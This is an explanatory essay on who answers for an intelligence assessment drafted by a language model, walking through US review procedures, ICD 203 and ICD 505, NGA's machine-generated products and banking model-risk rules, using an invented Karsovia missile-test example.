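# Who answers for an intelligence judgment that an AI model drafted

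## How an intelligence judgment is written, reviewed and signed

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into conclusions for people who make decisions. Spies, satellites and intercepted communications supply raw reports. Analysts compare the reports, work out what they mean, and write an assessment. The assessment becomes finished intelligence once the agency has reviewed it and released it to its readers, who may be presidents, ministers, commanders or their staffs. Because a busy reader may read no further, the main conclusions usually appear at the top as key judgments, each with a likelihood and a level of confidence.

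In April 2026 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) announced that large language models, AI systems that produce or reshape text, would help its analysts draft those key judgments. When a judgment turns out wrong, a minister or a legislature may ask who made it and on what grounds, and using a model makes that question harder to answer. Accountability is the duty to answer it, and to bear consequences if the judgment was badly made. Ownership means that an analyst stands behind a judgment as her own and can give and defend the reasons for it. When the drafter, meaning whoever writes the first full version, was always an analyst, she usually owned the judgment, because someone who had spent a week composing it could normally explain it. When the drafter is a model, an official can be accountable for a judgment that nobody owns.

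### One assessment from request to release

Suppose a deputy national security adviser wants to know whether Karsovia, an invented country, will resume testing long-range missiles this winter. The request goes to the analyst who covers Karsovia. At the CIA, the briefers who take intelligence to senior officials in the morning often bring back such requests. Linda Weissgold, who briefed President George W. Bush and later ran the agency's analysis directorate, said on the CIA's podcast *The Langley Files* that she briefed the President six days a week and came back with "taskings and feedback". Before the analyst starts writing, she and her manager have to settle whether the question is if Karsovia *will* test or if it *could*, because each calls for a different paper.

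The analyst then reads the forty reports, of which three matter most. A human source says the Karsovian president has put off testing until trade talks with a neighbour are over. Satellite photographs show no fuel deliveries at the test site. In an intercepted call, two engineers discuss taking leave in January. The analyst also knows a few things that aren't in the reports, for instance that the same source was wrong by four months about the timing of the last test. She tries out her argument on colleagues. Weissgold called analysis "a team sport" and spoke of "very strident debates" meant to get to the crux of a position.

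Her draft opens with the key judgment that Karsovia is unlikely to resume long-range missile tests before April. The second sentence assigns this judgment moderate confidence because it relies on one human source and on the assumption that the trade talks will last the winter. Nobody else has worked on the draft yet.

The draft then goes through the review chain, the successive checks by supervisors and editors inside one agency. Agencies review drafts differently and publish few of their internal rules. One that did become public is *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Production of Finished Intelligence* (2022), the instruction for the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Under its procedure, the Karsovia paper would go to at least two qualified reviewers in the analyst's own centre, the second senior to the first. They check its scope, accuracy, logic, sourcing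 and clarity, and whether the right offices have seen the draft. The author discusses their comments and makes or otherwise resolves the edits. The paper moves on only when each reviewer is satisfied.

Suppose the first reviewer thinks "unlikely" is too cautious and proposes "very unlikely". On the official American scale, that would lower the chance of a test from between 20 and 45 percent to between 5 and 20 percent. The analyst objects that the source has been badly wrong about timing before, and they keep "unlikely". The exchange takes two minutes, and the finished paper doesn't record it. It still works as a check on the judgment because the analyst can give a reason that wasn't on the page.

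The paper also goes through coordination, in which other offices or agencies comment on the draft, ask for changes or agree to it. Missile engineers at another agency may think the test site has fuel in storage, in which case the missing deliveries mean little. If they cannot persuade the analyst, they can enter a dissent, a recorded disagreement that agencies often print beside the majority view. At DHS, the mission manager, who heads the centre, must resolve dissents and critical comments to everyone's satisfaction or send them to the deputy under secretary and, if necessary, the under secretary. The mission manager also does the centre's final review of the paper. Privacy, civil liberties and legal offices receive every product, but they must formally clear only certain kinds, such as papers that identify individuals.

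At DHS, the research director oversees a final edit for style and format and may suggest further changes to the author or the mission manager. The deputy under secretary, or someone the deputy designates, then does a last review and approves release on behalf of the under secretary. The deputy may shorten the whole procedure in a crisis. After release, the research director's staff evaluate and audit products and report periodically to the office's leadership, including on any substantive recalls and revisions.

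An escaped error is a mistake in the draft that gets past all of these people and reaches the reader. If it does enough damage, it leads to a post-mortem, which is an inquiry into what went wrong and who was responsible.

### Whose name is on it

In the DHS procedure, the closest thing to a signature is the deputy under secretary's approval, and that official may have spent a few minutes on a paper that took the analyst a week. American finished intelligence commonly carries the name of an office and a contact for questions, but no personal byline. The agency's records can show who wrote and reviewed the text. DHS also requires everyone involved in producing or reviewing finished intelligence to have those duties in their performance plans, so supervisors can hold them accountable for that work.

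The analyst of record is the person named or recorded as responsible for the substance of a product, whoever drafted it. The term is working usage, and no public directive appears to define it. It does not occur in the main American directive on analytic standards or in the DHS instruction, which refers simply to the personnel "who authored" a product. The lack of a definition was harmless while the author and the responsible analyst were obviously the same person. Once a model writes the draft, "who authored" could mean the analyst who wrote the prompt, the one who edited the result, or the one who covers Karsovia but was on leave when the draft was written.

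Public corrections tend to name the institution rather than the people who wrote or approved the product. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Director John Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products for failing tradecraft standards and the test of political independence. An advisory board to the President had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade. The announcement names the board, Ratcliffe and the deputy director who led the internal review, but no author, reviewer or approver of the products. The three papers released with it cover white women in violent extremism, pressure on LGBT activists and shortages of contraceptives. These subjects were politically charged under an administration that had promised to root out left-wing bias in intelligence, so the episode is poor evidence of how often ordinary review fails. But it shows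 that a product can pass every internal check and still be withdrawn more than ten years later by people who had no part in producing it.

### The standards the text has to meet

The official standards go back to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and it created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee the American agencies as a group. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director to make one person or office responsible for the integrity of analysis. According to the summary on the legal reference site PolicyRisk, that person or office must ensure that finished intelligence is timely, unbiased, free of political motive, based on all available information and properly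 analysed. They may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any particular product.

The Director's office, ODNI, set out the detail in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced one from 2007. It has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence, and it must meet nine further standards of tradecraft, the intelligence profession's word for its working methods. Those nine require a product to:

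1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. express and explain its uncertainties;
3. keep the underlying information apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to its readers and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed, or not, since earlier products;
8. make accurate judgments, without dodging the difficult ones;
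9. use visual material where it helps.

Some of these requirements are quite mechanical, and software could check a good part of them. The second standard contains the likelihood scale that the analyst and her reviewer argued over, with seven bands from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). It also bars a product from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which is why the Karsovia judgment needs two sentences. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how a product cites its sources. Other requirements are much harder to verify from the text alone. Under the third standard, the paper should state its assumption about the trade talks openly and explain what happens to the judgment if that assumption fails. Any reader can see whether the paper does this, but only a person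 who knows the argument can tell whether the stated assumption is the one the argument depends on.

ICD 203 assigns duties to several people but does not state who answers for an individual judgment. Analysts must work objectively and with awareness of "their own assumptions and reasoning". The head of each agency must ensure that its products apply the standards, run a programme to evaluate them, and name someone to handle analysts' concerns. An ombuds at ODNI takes complaints that an agency's own procedures have not settled, and a note in the U.S. Code requires an annual report to Congress on the incidents that analysts bring to ombuds of this kind.

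ODNI has amended the directive since 2015. A 2022 amendment strengthened the ombuds, and a later one, apparently from June 2023, required yearly training in the standards for analysts. Neither changed the standards, and no revision from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The directive does not mention AI models or any other software that writes. American rules on AI are mainly in a separate directive, ICD 505.

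### Where models now come in

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's plans for AI on 9 April 2026 at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) is the fullest press account. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to look into. He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but he expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

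Politico's story, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), gives the timetable as "the next couple of years" and reports Ellis's promise that humans will make the key decisions. For the Karsovia paper, the tasks he listed would cover the drafting, the editing and part of the supervisor's review. He called these tasks basic, which is a little odd, because the adviser mostly wanted the paper to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The 2004 law also separates the producer of a text from the official who checks it, whereas the same set of tools, perhaps the same model, would do some of both.

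Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is unclear how much the AI did alone, because the accounts disagree and none quotes the sentence in which he announced it. Government Executive says only that AI generated the report, while Politico called the report "autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, says no human was involved. The host's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted". A blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA’s AI Frontier* (2026), links the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If that is right, the document may have been a report of collected information rather than a finished assessment, but no other account confirms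 the link.

A cautious reading of "written without humans" is that a model produced the text of some kind of report. The phrase doesn't settle whether a person reviewed and approved the text, which matters most for accountability. Machine-generated products are different because an agency releases them with no human drafting or editing of the individual item. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already issues such products, and the process owner, the official who approved the automated process, answers for its output as a whole. The accounts of the speech don't indicate whether the CIA's report had a process owner, an analyst of record or neither.

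Later statements have mostly been about speed. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. It also describes a reorganisation of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic eavesdropping service, that includes a new centre for AI. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Ellis returned to the subject in September, saying that AI can cut hundreds of hours of work to hours (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). According to SCSP's summary, technical staff can deploy ChatDIA, a tool associated with the Defense Intelligence Agency, to military commands in as little as three months.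 Sir Richard Moore, the former chief of Britain's MI6, told the same summit that AI shortens the time between picking up battlefield information and acting on it.

There is less on responsibility. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and said that good intelligence will always need good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not say which people, or at what point in the production of an assessment. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, came closer to a working rule at the April summit. He said analysts should be allowed to experiment widely with AI, but its unrefined output should be kept away from policymakers. That rule depends entirely on how well the output is refined before policymakers see it.

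### What the process took for granted

Weissgold said the basis of her directorate's tradecraft was being able to explain "why you think what you think" and being ready for pushback. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal, argues that policymakers already delegate to an intelligence service the observing and sense-making they cannot do first-hand. An analyst who lets a model write the key judgment delegates part of that sense-making again, but must still explain the judgment when the policymaker pushes back.

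Some of the Karsovia process would work much the same if a model wrote the draft. An editor can fix a clumsy sentence whoever wrote it, and a reviewer can compare a citation with the report it cites. But the analyst won the argument over "very unlikely" because she had built the estimate herself and remembered why it was not lower. If a model had supplied "unlikely" and she had read it and found it reasonable, she might well have found the reviewer's "very unlikely" reasonable too.

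The wording of ICD 203 rests on the same assumption. The confidence level in a product is the analyst's confidence, which may rest partly on her understanding of the topic. Under the accuracy standard, the reader should receive the message the analyst intended. A model can write "moderate confidence" when no person has formed any confidence in the judgment.

Speakers at the April summit worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay on digital tools in general, US Navy intelligence analyst Edmondson describes a slower problem. He argues that systems that reward speed and legibility can make deep understanding harder to maintain, and that the effect rarely appears as an immediate error. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, a review chain that looks for errors in the text could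 keep approving good-looking papers for some time after the understanding behind them had weakened. Which steps between the adviser's request and the deputy's approval, then, worked only because a human had written the draft?

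## Whom the rules hold answerable when a model contributes

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, known as ICD 505, is the main American directive on AI in the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. The amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops the duties of a diversity office and leaves the sections on responsibility unchanged. Much of the text concerns administration, such as who chairs the council of chief AI officers and how to classify what an AI system produces. The two short sections that matter most for the Karsovia judgment are D.6, which covers the people who use AI, and D.4, which covers what an agency must do when AI gets something wrong.

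### What ICD 505 asks of people

Under D.6, intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive with the help of AI. If Karsovia tests a missile in February, nobody can answer a congressional committee just by saying that the model wrote "unlikely". But "remain" only preserves the responsibility people already had, and ICD 203 never settled who answers for an individual judgment. "Personnel" doesn't settle it either, since it could mean one analyst or everyone in the centre.

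D.6 also requires that personnel be able to review and challenge the AI's recommendations or findings, and to reject or replace them when appropriate. This binds the agency, which may not install a tool whose output its analysts have to accept, but it doesn't oblige an analyst to challenge anything. An analyst who could have rejected every draft in a year and rejected none has still complied with this part of D.6.

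Under a third requirement, personnel must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with, and they are accountable for keeping to it. This is easier to enforce because a supervisor can establish that somebody used a translation tool to draft a key judgment, but would find it much harder to establish that somebody accepted a permitted draft too readily.

To challenge a draft, an analyst needs a way to check it. Section D.7 therefore requires agencies to keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and its outputs, as far as practicable. Where relevant, agencies must also design their tools so that personnel can meet ICD 203 and the companion directive on sourcing. With the Karsovia draft, traceability would let the analyst confirm that the model had received the satellite photographs and the intercepted call. It would not show why the draft used "unlikely", or flag that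 the model had no information about the human source's earlier four-month mistake.

D.6 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive sets no threshold for substantial influence. Drafting the Karsovia judgment would surely count, and tidying its grammar probably would not. It is unclear how an agency would treat a one-word change, such as a model suggesting "unlikely" in place of the analyst's "very unlikely".

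### What it asks of agencies

Section D.4, titled "Accountability", mostly regulates the tools. Each agency must have a chief AI officer who oversees its AI from adoption to removal. The agency, through that officer, must set up processes for "identifying accountability for and responding to" outputs that are unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased. These processes must include telling users how to give feedback on performance, dealing with performance outside the expected range, and following the rules on reporting to oversight bodies. An agency could do all three well without finding out which person should have caught an error.

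The audits have a similar focus. AI must be auditable for performance and compliance with guidance, and the agency must audit it periodically. Once the intelligence community's chief AI officer has designated a central registry, agencies must also record each of their models in it. The registry would help an investigator learn which model the Karsovia analyst had used, but it doesn't record who relied on a particular output or why. Other provisions require agencies to approve each proposed use of AI and to test for unexpected shifts in performance. Agencies must also warn the chief AI officer of changes that could seriously harm another agency's work, 30 days ahead if they expect them.

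Suppose the Karsovian test happens, and the model turns out to have left out a report of fuel stored underground. The analyst had checked the draft against the three reports it cited and found no errors. Her reviewer had checked the logic. The week before, the office that runs the tool had switched to the supplier's new version, which handled long sets of reports less well. ICD 505 concerns nearly everyone involved.

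| Role | What ICD 505 assigns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Accountability, as one of the "personnel", for analysis derived with AI, and for using the tool as approved | Whether the responsible analyst is the one who prompted, the one who edited or the one who covers the country |
| Reviewer | The same general accountability | Whether a model's draft calls for more checking than a colleague's |
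| Agency's chief AI officer | Oversight of the tools and of the processes for handling bad outputs | Whether this officer answers for a bad output or only helps to find who does |
| Agency head | Duty to ensure testing, audits, registration and approval of uses | How far these duties extend to a single judgment |
| Supplier | No direct duty for the analysis, though agencies must be able to share information about risky contractor systems | Any share of the blame |

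The directive uses the phrase "accountable official" for one person, the chief AI officer of the whole intelligence community, who is accountable for implementing the directive. It does not separately list the manager who switched the Karsovia tool to the new version, though the agency's own rules might.

This vagueness is defensible, because the American intelligence agencies write very different things and a single directive could hardly specify whether the desk analyst or the centre's head should answer for each of them. D.4 leaves that decision to the agencies. An agency could settle it in a page by adding the drafting tool to an instruction like the one at DHS, where the performance plans of authors and reviewers already cover their part in production. But if an agency waits until a judgment has failed, it will be dividing responsibility among people who already know what they stand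 to lose.

Apart from its risk-management provision, the directive does not apply to AI that is free to the public, used by agencies on the public's terms without modification, and otherwise lawful to use. If an analyst lawfully used a free public chatbot to help draft an unclassified paper, the accountability clause in D.6 would not cover that use, though ICD 203 would still govern the paper. This gap is odd, since a free chatbot is the tool an agency knows least about.

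### The memorandum behind the directive

ICD 505 was partly meant to carry out National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 with a companion framework on managing AI risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order to speed up AI purchases, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

The better reading of "associated guidance" is that it doesn't include ICD 505, though this is a matter of interpretation. The directive lists its legal authorities as the National Security Act, a 2022 statute on AI in the intelligence agencies and a long-standing executive order on intelligence, but not NSM-25. The new memorandum also tells the agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance arrives, which would make little sense if it had already cancelled them all. ODNI's list of directives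 still included ICD 505 after the June memorandum.

The directive remains in place, but parts of it now refer to rescinded documents. It tells agencies to perform impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and to base their risk management on the restrictions and minimum practices in NSM-25 and its framework. Sections D.4 and D.6 don't depend on NSM-25, so the rules on responsibility stand, but the status of some safeguards meant to keep bad tools from reaching analysts is uncertain.

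Under NSPM-11's accountability paragraph, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their people meet certain obligations at every level of command. These titles are more specific than "personnel", because an agency head is an identifiable person. But the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. A judgment about Karsovia that was politically neutral and lawful but badly reasoned would breach none of them, except perhaps on a very broad reading.

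The memorandum gave officials until early September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, and until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. No such governance policy appears to be public. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that the Director's office, then under Tulsi Gabbard, was drafting its own policy framework and standards. Her successor, Jay Clayton, has since also taken charge of the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). As Director, Clayton would sign a revised ICD 505, and he now also leads domestic discussions on technology and economic policy.

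### The statute and some allied rules

In section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Congress also requires the Director to set policies on how the agencies acquire, develop and use AI, and to review them every year. The policies must specify how to monitor a model's performance, when to retrain or retire it, how to audit it and what documents to give the auditor. They must also explain how agencies will set performance objectives for outside suppliers and enforce them by contract. This is about as close as the American rules come to giving a supplier a share of responsibility, but the supplier answers to the agency for the product's performance, and a policymaker misled by an assessment could not invoke that responsibility.

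Amendments passed in December 2025 extended the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. That would include most commercial language models an agency might use for drafting. The amendments also require testing standards proportionate to risk. The law names machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of common uses that should have such standards. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention drafting assessments.

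The new testing provision lists "accountability" among the qualities of an AI model that the standards should measure, alongside performance, safety and fairness. A model can't be accountable for anything in the ordinary sense, because it has no career to lose and nobody can call it before a committee. The term makes sense here if it means that a model keeps good records. Section 3334m doesn't assign any person to answer for an analytic judgment.

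Several allied rules are no more definite, or do not cover intelligence agencies at all. The British Ministry of Defence, which includes Defence Intelligence, adopted ethical principles for AI in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. One requires human responsibility for AI-enabled systems to be clearly established. The principle is sound, but it leaves others to determine who is responsible. Australia's 2024 policy on responsible use of AI in government required agencies to designate accountable officials, but it exempted the national intelligence community. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

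### When no person drafted the product

All these rules are weakest when a product has no human drafter. D.6 holds personnel accountable for analysis they derive from "insights gleaned using AI". The phrase suggests a person who reads the AI's output and uses it to write or decide, but in a machine-generated product the output goes straight to the reader.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite images, maps and other location data, has issued AI-generated products since at least June 2025. That month, its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in Washington that the agency had adopted a template to go around every AI-generated product, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that these products were already reaching the highest levels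 of government, and that Whitworth believed NGA was the first American intelligence agency to label them routinely.

According to Whitworth, the label uses a matrix to show which steps were automatic, such as whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in the matrix for each product. NGA declined to publish the label or its full text, so outsiders can't tell how much it reveals about reliability. Whitworth's description is slightly inconsistent, because he called the products "100 percent machine-generated" while the matrix seems to allow for products that are only partly machine-generated.

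He gave a good reason for the label, which was that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president should know what they are looking at "so that they can assess and possibly ask additional questions". In the published account, he did not say whom they would ask. The label meets the aim of ICD 505's notice requirement, and readers can see from it that the person they would usually ask is missing, but it would be more useful if it included a contact. The CIA's first AI-generated report would raise the same problem if it really had no human author or editor.

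NGA does check the systems that make these products. In 2024 it began a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop (2024) described its aim as a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. These models pick out objects in images, unlike the language models that draft text. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This evaluation comes before the product, so a model accredited for sound development and testing can still mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

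The agency has since widened the effort. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on intelligence’* (2026) describes a campaign that invites companies to have their computer vision models accredited in a 90-day process. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also mentions a training programme, GREAT, to teach developers and users to assess risk and responsibility. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization". These measures may well improve the products, but they don't identify the official who answers when a product is wrong.

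### The process owner, as banks have known it

The process owner is the obvious candidate to answer for the judgment, but NGA has not publicly given anyone that title. The role is best developed in a profession well outside intelligence.

Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, or to estimate how much a trading desk might lose in a day. No manager can reason through each of a million credit scores. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using such models. The Federal Reserve's version became known as SR 11-7. Under the OCC's version (2011), each model should have an owner with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". The owner ensures that the bank develops and uses the model properly, and that the model goes through validation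 before use.

As a rule, the people who validate a model should not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The guidance calls the aim "effective challenge", which requires incentives to find faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them fixed. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Banks that buy a model must still validate their own use of it, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

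Two further banking practices would translate well to an intelligence agency. Banks should track how often users override a model by ignoring, altering or reversing its output, because a high rate suggests that the model needs work. They should also compare outputs with what later happened. An agency could log how often analysts change a model's "unlikely" to another likelihood, and which version proved more accurate.

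By this standard, the intelligence rules combine jobs that the banks kept apart. ICD 505 has each agency audit its own AI but does not require the auditors to be independent of the office that runs the tool. When NGA named Mark Munsell chief AI officer, he kept his job as head of the directorate for data and digital innovation. His duties included both recommending new AI projects and establishing their governance, partly through AGAIM. One person can do both honestly, but the 2011 guidance would have called for someone else, with no project to promote, to decide whether the models worked.

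However, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the earlier banking guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the call for "sufficient independence", but its test of validation is the rigour of the review, with less weight on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It drops the role of model owner and instead recommends that banks specify which individuals are responsible for key activities at each stage of a model's life. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

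It also excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and AI agents, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The companion notice, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future", but there is no sign yet that the regulators have issued it. So the rules that best fit the process owner were written for models that produce numbers, and the regulators who know those rules best chose not to extend them to models that produce prose. The idea is still worth borrowing, with some care, because an owner and an independent validator are useful for any system that can repeat the same failure many times.

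### Can a track record answer for one judgment?

One argument for making the process owner responsible is the volume of output. NGA's Maven programme produces so many detections in images and video that, if an analyst had to sign each one, the signatures would soon no longer be evidence of review. A process owner can answer for the whole output because she can know the error rate, the conditions in which the system fails and the date of its last test.

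The process owner can also respond to errors by withdrawing the model, retraining it, or forbidding its use over snow, whereas an analyst who spots a wrong detection corrects only one product. If accountability is meant to improve later judgments, it makes sense to place it on the person who can change the process.

The objection comes from readers such as the deputy national security adviser, who asks why a test is "unlikely" and not "very unlikely". The process owner replies that the system's "unlikely" judgments came true 31 percent of the time last year, well inside the official band of 20 to 45 percent. That is a better answer than many human analysts could give about themselves, but the adviser was asking about Karsovia. She may have heard that the trade talks are failing, and she wants to know whether their failure would change the judgment. The process owner has never read the forty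 reports, so cannot tell her.

The 2011 bank guidance acknowledges this limit when it discusses comparing forecasts with results: "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values." A bank can accept this because a bad loan is one of thousands, and the profits on the others cover the loss. A president who decides not to move a warship because of one assessment can't average the result over the rest of the year's assessments.

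The objection is also statistical, because a small number of judgments may not reveal a faulty process. For example, an automated process might label events "very unlikely", which on the official scale means a 5 to 20 percent chance, when they happen 30 percent of the time. Over 20 such judgments, a sound process should on average see between one and four of the events occur. If the judgments are independent, the faulty process still has about a 24 percent chance of seeing four or fewer and therefore appearing sound. Over 200 judgments the corresponding range is 10 to 40, and the faulty process would stay within it only about once in a thousand times. A system that labels images can make 200 judgments quickly, but a desk that issues one a month would need more than sixteen years.

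An agency could reach 200 judgments sooner by pooling them from every desk, but the more it pools, the less relevant the record is to any one case. For most key judgments, the record can't be both large and closely matched to the case. Good results on elections and harvests are weak evidence about a missile-test judgment that depends on one human source with a history of getting dates wrong.

A defender of process responsibility might reply that the agency can always put an analyst on call to read the evidence and answer the adviser's questions. This works rather well for images, because an imagery analyst can look at the supposed missile launcher and say within minutes whether the machine was right. With the Karsovia paper, the analyst would have to read the reports, weigh the source and decide what she thinks about the trade talks. That would be a new assessment, delivered several days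 late, and she may not agree with the one the adviser has already used.

So the process owner suits products that are numerous, alike and quick to check, and for these she is probably better to hold responsible than an analyst who signs without looking. Whitworth made an exception for some of NGA's work, saying that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation the model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". A key judgment about a foreign government's intentions belongs with these exceptions. It still needs a process owner, because someone has to answer for the switch to the new version that lost the fuel report. But the adviser also needs an analyst of record who can tell her, on the day she asks, why the chance of a test isn't below 20 percent.

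## What an analyst must do to own a judgment a model drafted

An agency can quickly name an analyst of record for the Karsovia paper, but whether she can explain the "unlikely" judgment to the deputy national security adviser depends on what she did before she was named. When analysts wrote their own drafts, the name on a paper meant that the analyst had written it, had checked it, and would answer for it. Nobody had much reason to separate the three, because one person could normally do all of them.

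An analyst can't truthfully say she wrote a judgment that a model drafted. She can still promise to answer for it, but an agency can demand that promise from someone who has never opened the file. If she says she checked the draft, she may mean that she compared three citations with three reports, which takes ten minutes. Or she may mean that she worked through the evidence and reached the same judgment on her own, which could use up most of the time the model saved.

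None of the three claims makes the judgment the analyst's own. Writing the paper used to give her reasons for the judgment, almost as a by-product. If she didn't write it, she has to get those reasons by checking the draft, so she has to check well beyond the citations.

### Knowledge, control and reasons

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the conditions philosophers usually require for holding a person responsible fairly, before applying them to machines that learn. The person must know the particular facts surrounding her action, and she must be free to decide and to choose among suitable alternatives. Matthias adds that calling someone responsible can simply mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked.

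To own a key judgment, the analyst mostly needs to know about Karsovia. She also needs to know which reports the model received and what sort of mistakes it tends to make, but she doesn't need to understand its mathematics, just as she doesn't need to understand the optics of the satellite camera. She needs the facts that no report contains, such as the human source's four-month error about the last test. A model without that fact may rate the source too highly, and the analyst can correct for it only if she remembers the error.

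An analyst has control over a judgment if she could have changed it. ICD 505 protects her formal power to reject a model's output, but she may not feel that she has much of a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions in each emergency, and an AI system left six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

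Participants who only ever had one action to approve felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. People in the single-action group could always refuse the action, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

The participants were not drone experts, and they rated how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. An analyst also has longer than seven seconds. Still, approving or rejecting a finished draft is uncomfortably close to the single-action condition. An analyst who has time to reopen the draft and argue for a different likelihood has more of a real choice.

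Of these conditions, having reasons is the one a questioner can test directly. An analyst who has just read a fluent draft can repeat its argument without noticing that she is only repeating it, so the adviser learns more by asking something the draft doesn't cover. For example, he could ask whether a winter test would become likely if the trade talks collapsed next week, or whether the empty fuel site would still rule it out for a month or two. An analyst with her own reasons can work out an answer or say what she would have to find out first. If she has only borrowed the draft's reasons, she has to go back to the model.

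### Four ways to produce the same paper

Suppose the agency could produce the Karsovia paper in four ways, all with the same key judgment that a test before April is unlikely. The adviser calls the next morning, and the analyst has to answer questions without the model.

In the mildest case, the analyst writes the paper and the model polishes it. She has read the forty reports, chosen the likelihood and argued about it with colleagues. The danger is that a small change of wording will change the meaning. Where she wrote that the Karsovian president "has put off" testing until the talks end, the model may write "has ruled out", which the source never reported. She will catch this if she compares the two versions line by line. She can defend the judgment on the telephone as well as she could have without the model.

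She might instead give the model an outline with the judgment, the three reports that matter, the assumption about the trade talks and the source's poor record on dates. The model then writes the sentences that connect these points, and may make connections she hadn't made. It may write that the engineers' leave plans "confirm" the source's account, when she thought the call was weak evidence because engineers can cancel leave. She has to read such sentences as arguments and remove the ones she doesn't believe. But she settled on "unlikely" before the model wrote anything, so she can still tell the adviser why it isn't "very unlikely".

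Her position is much weaker if the model works straight from the sources and she edits the result. The model picks three reports out of forty and one likelihood out of seven, and she corrects a date, softens a sentence and checks the citations. Even if she rewrites half the sentences and every one is accurate, she can't tell the adviser why the other thirty-seven reports didn't matter, because she hasn't read them.

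She can repair this by reading the reports and writing down her own estimate before she looks at the model's. That puts her roughly where she would have been with the outline, but it means spending time on a paper that already looks finished.

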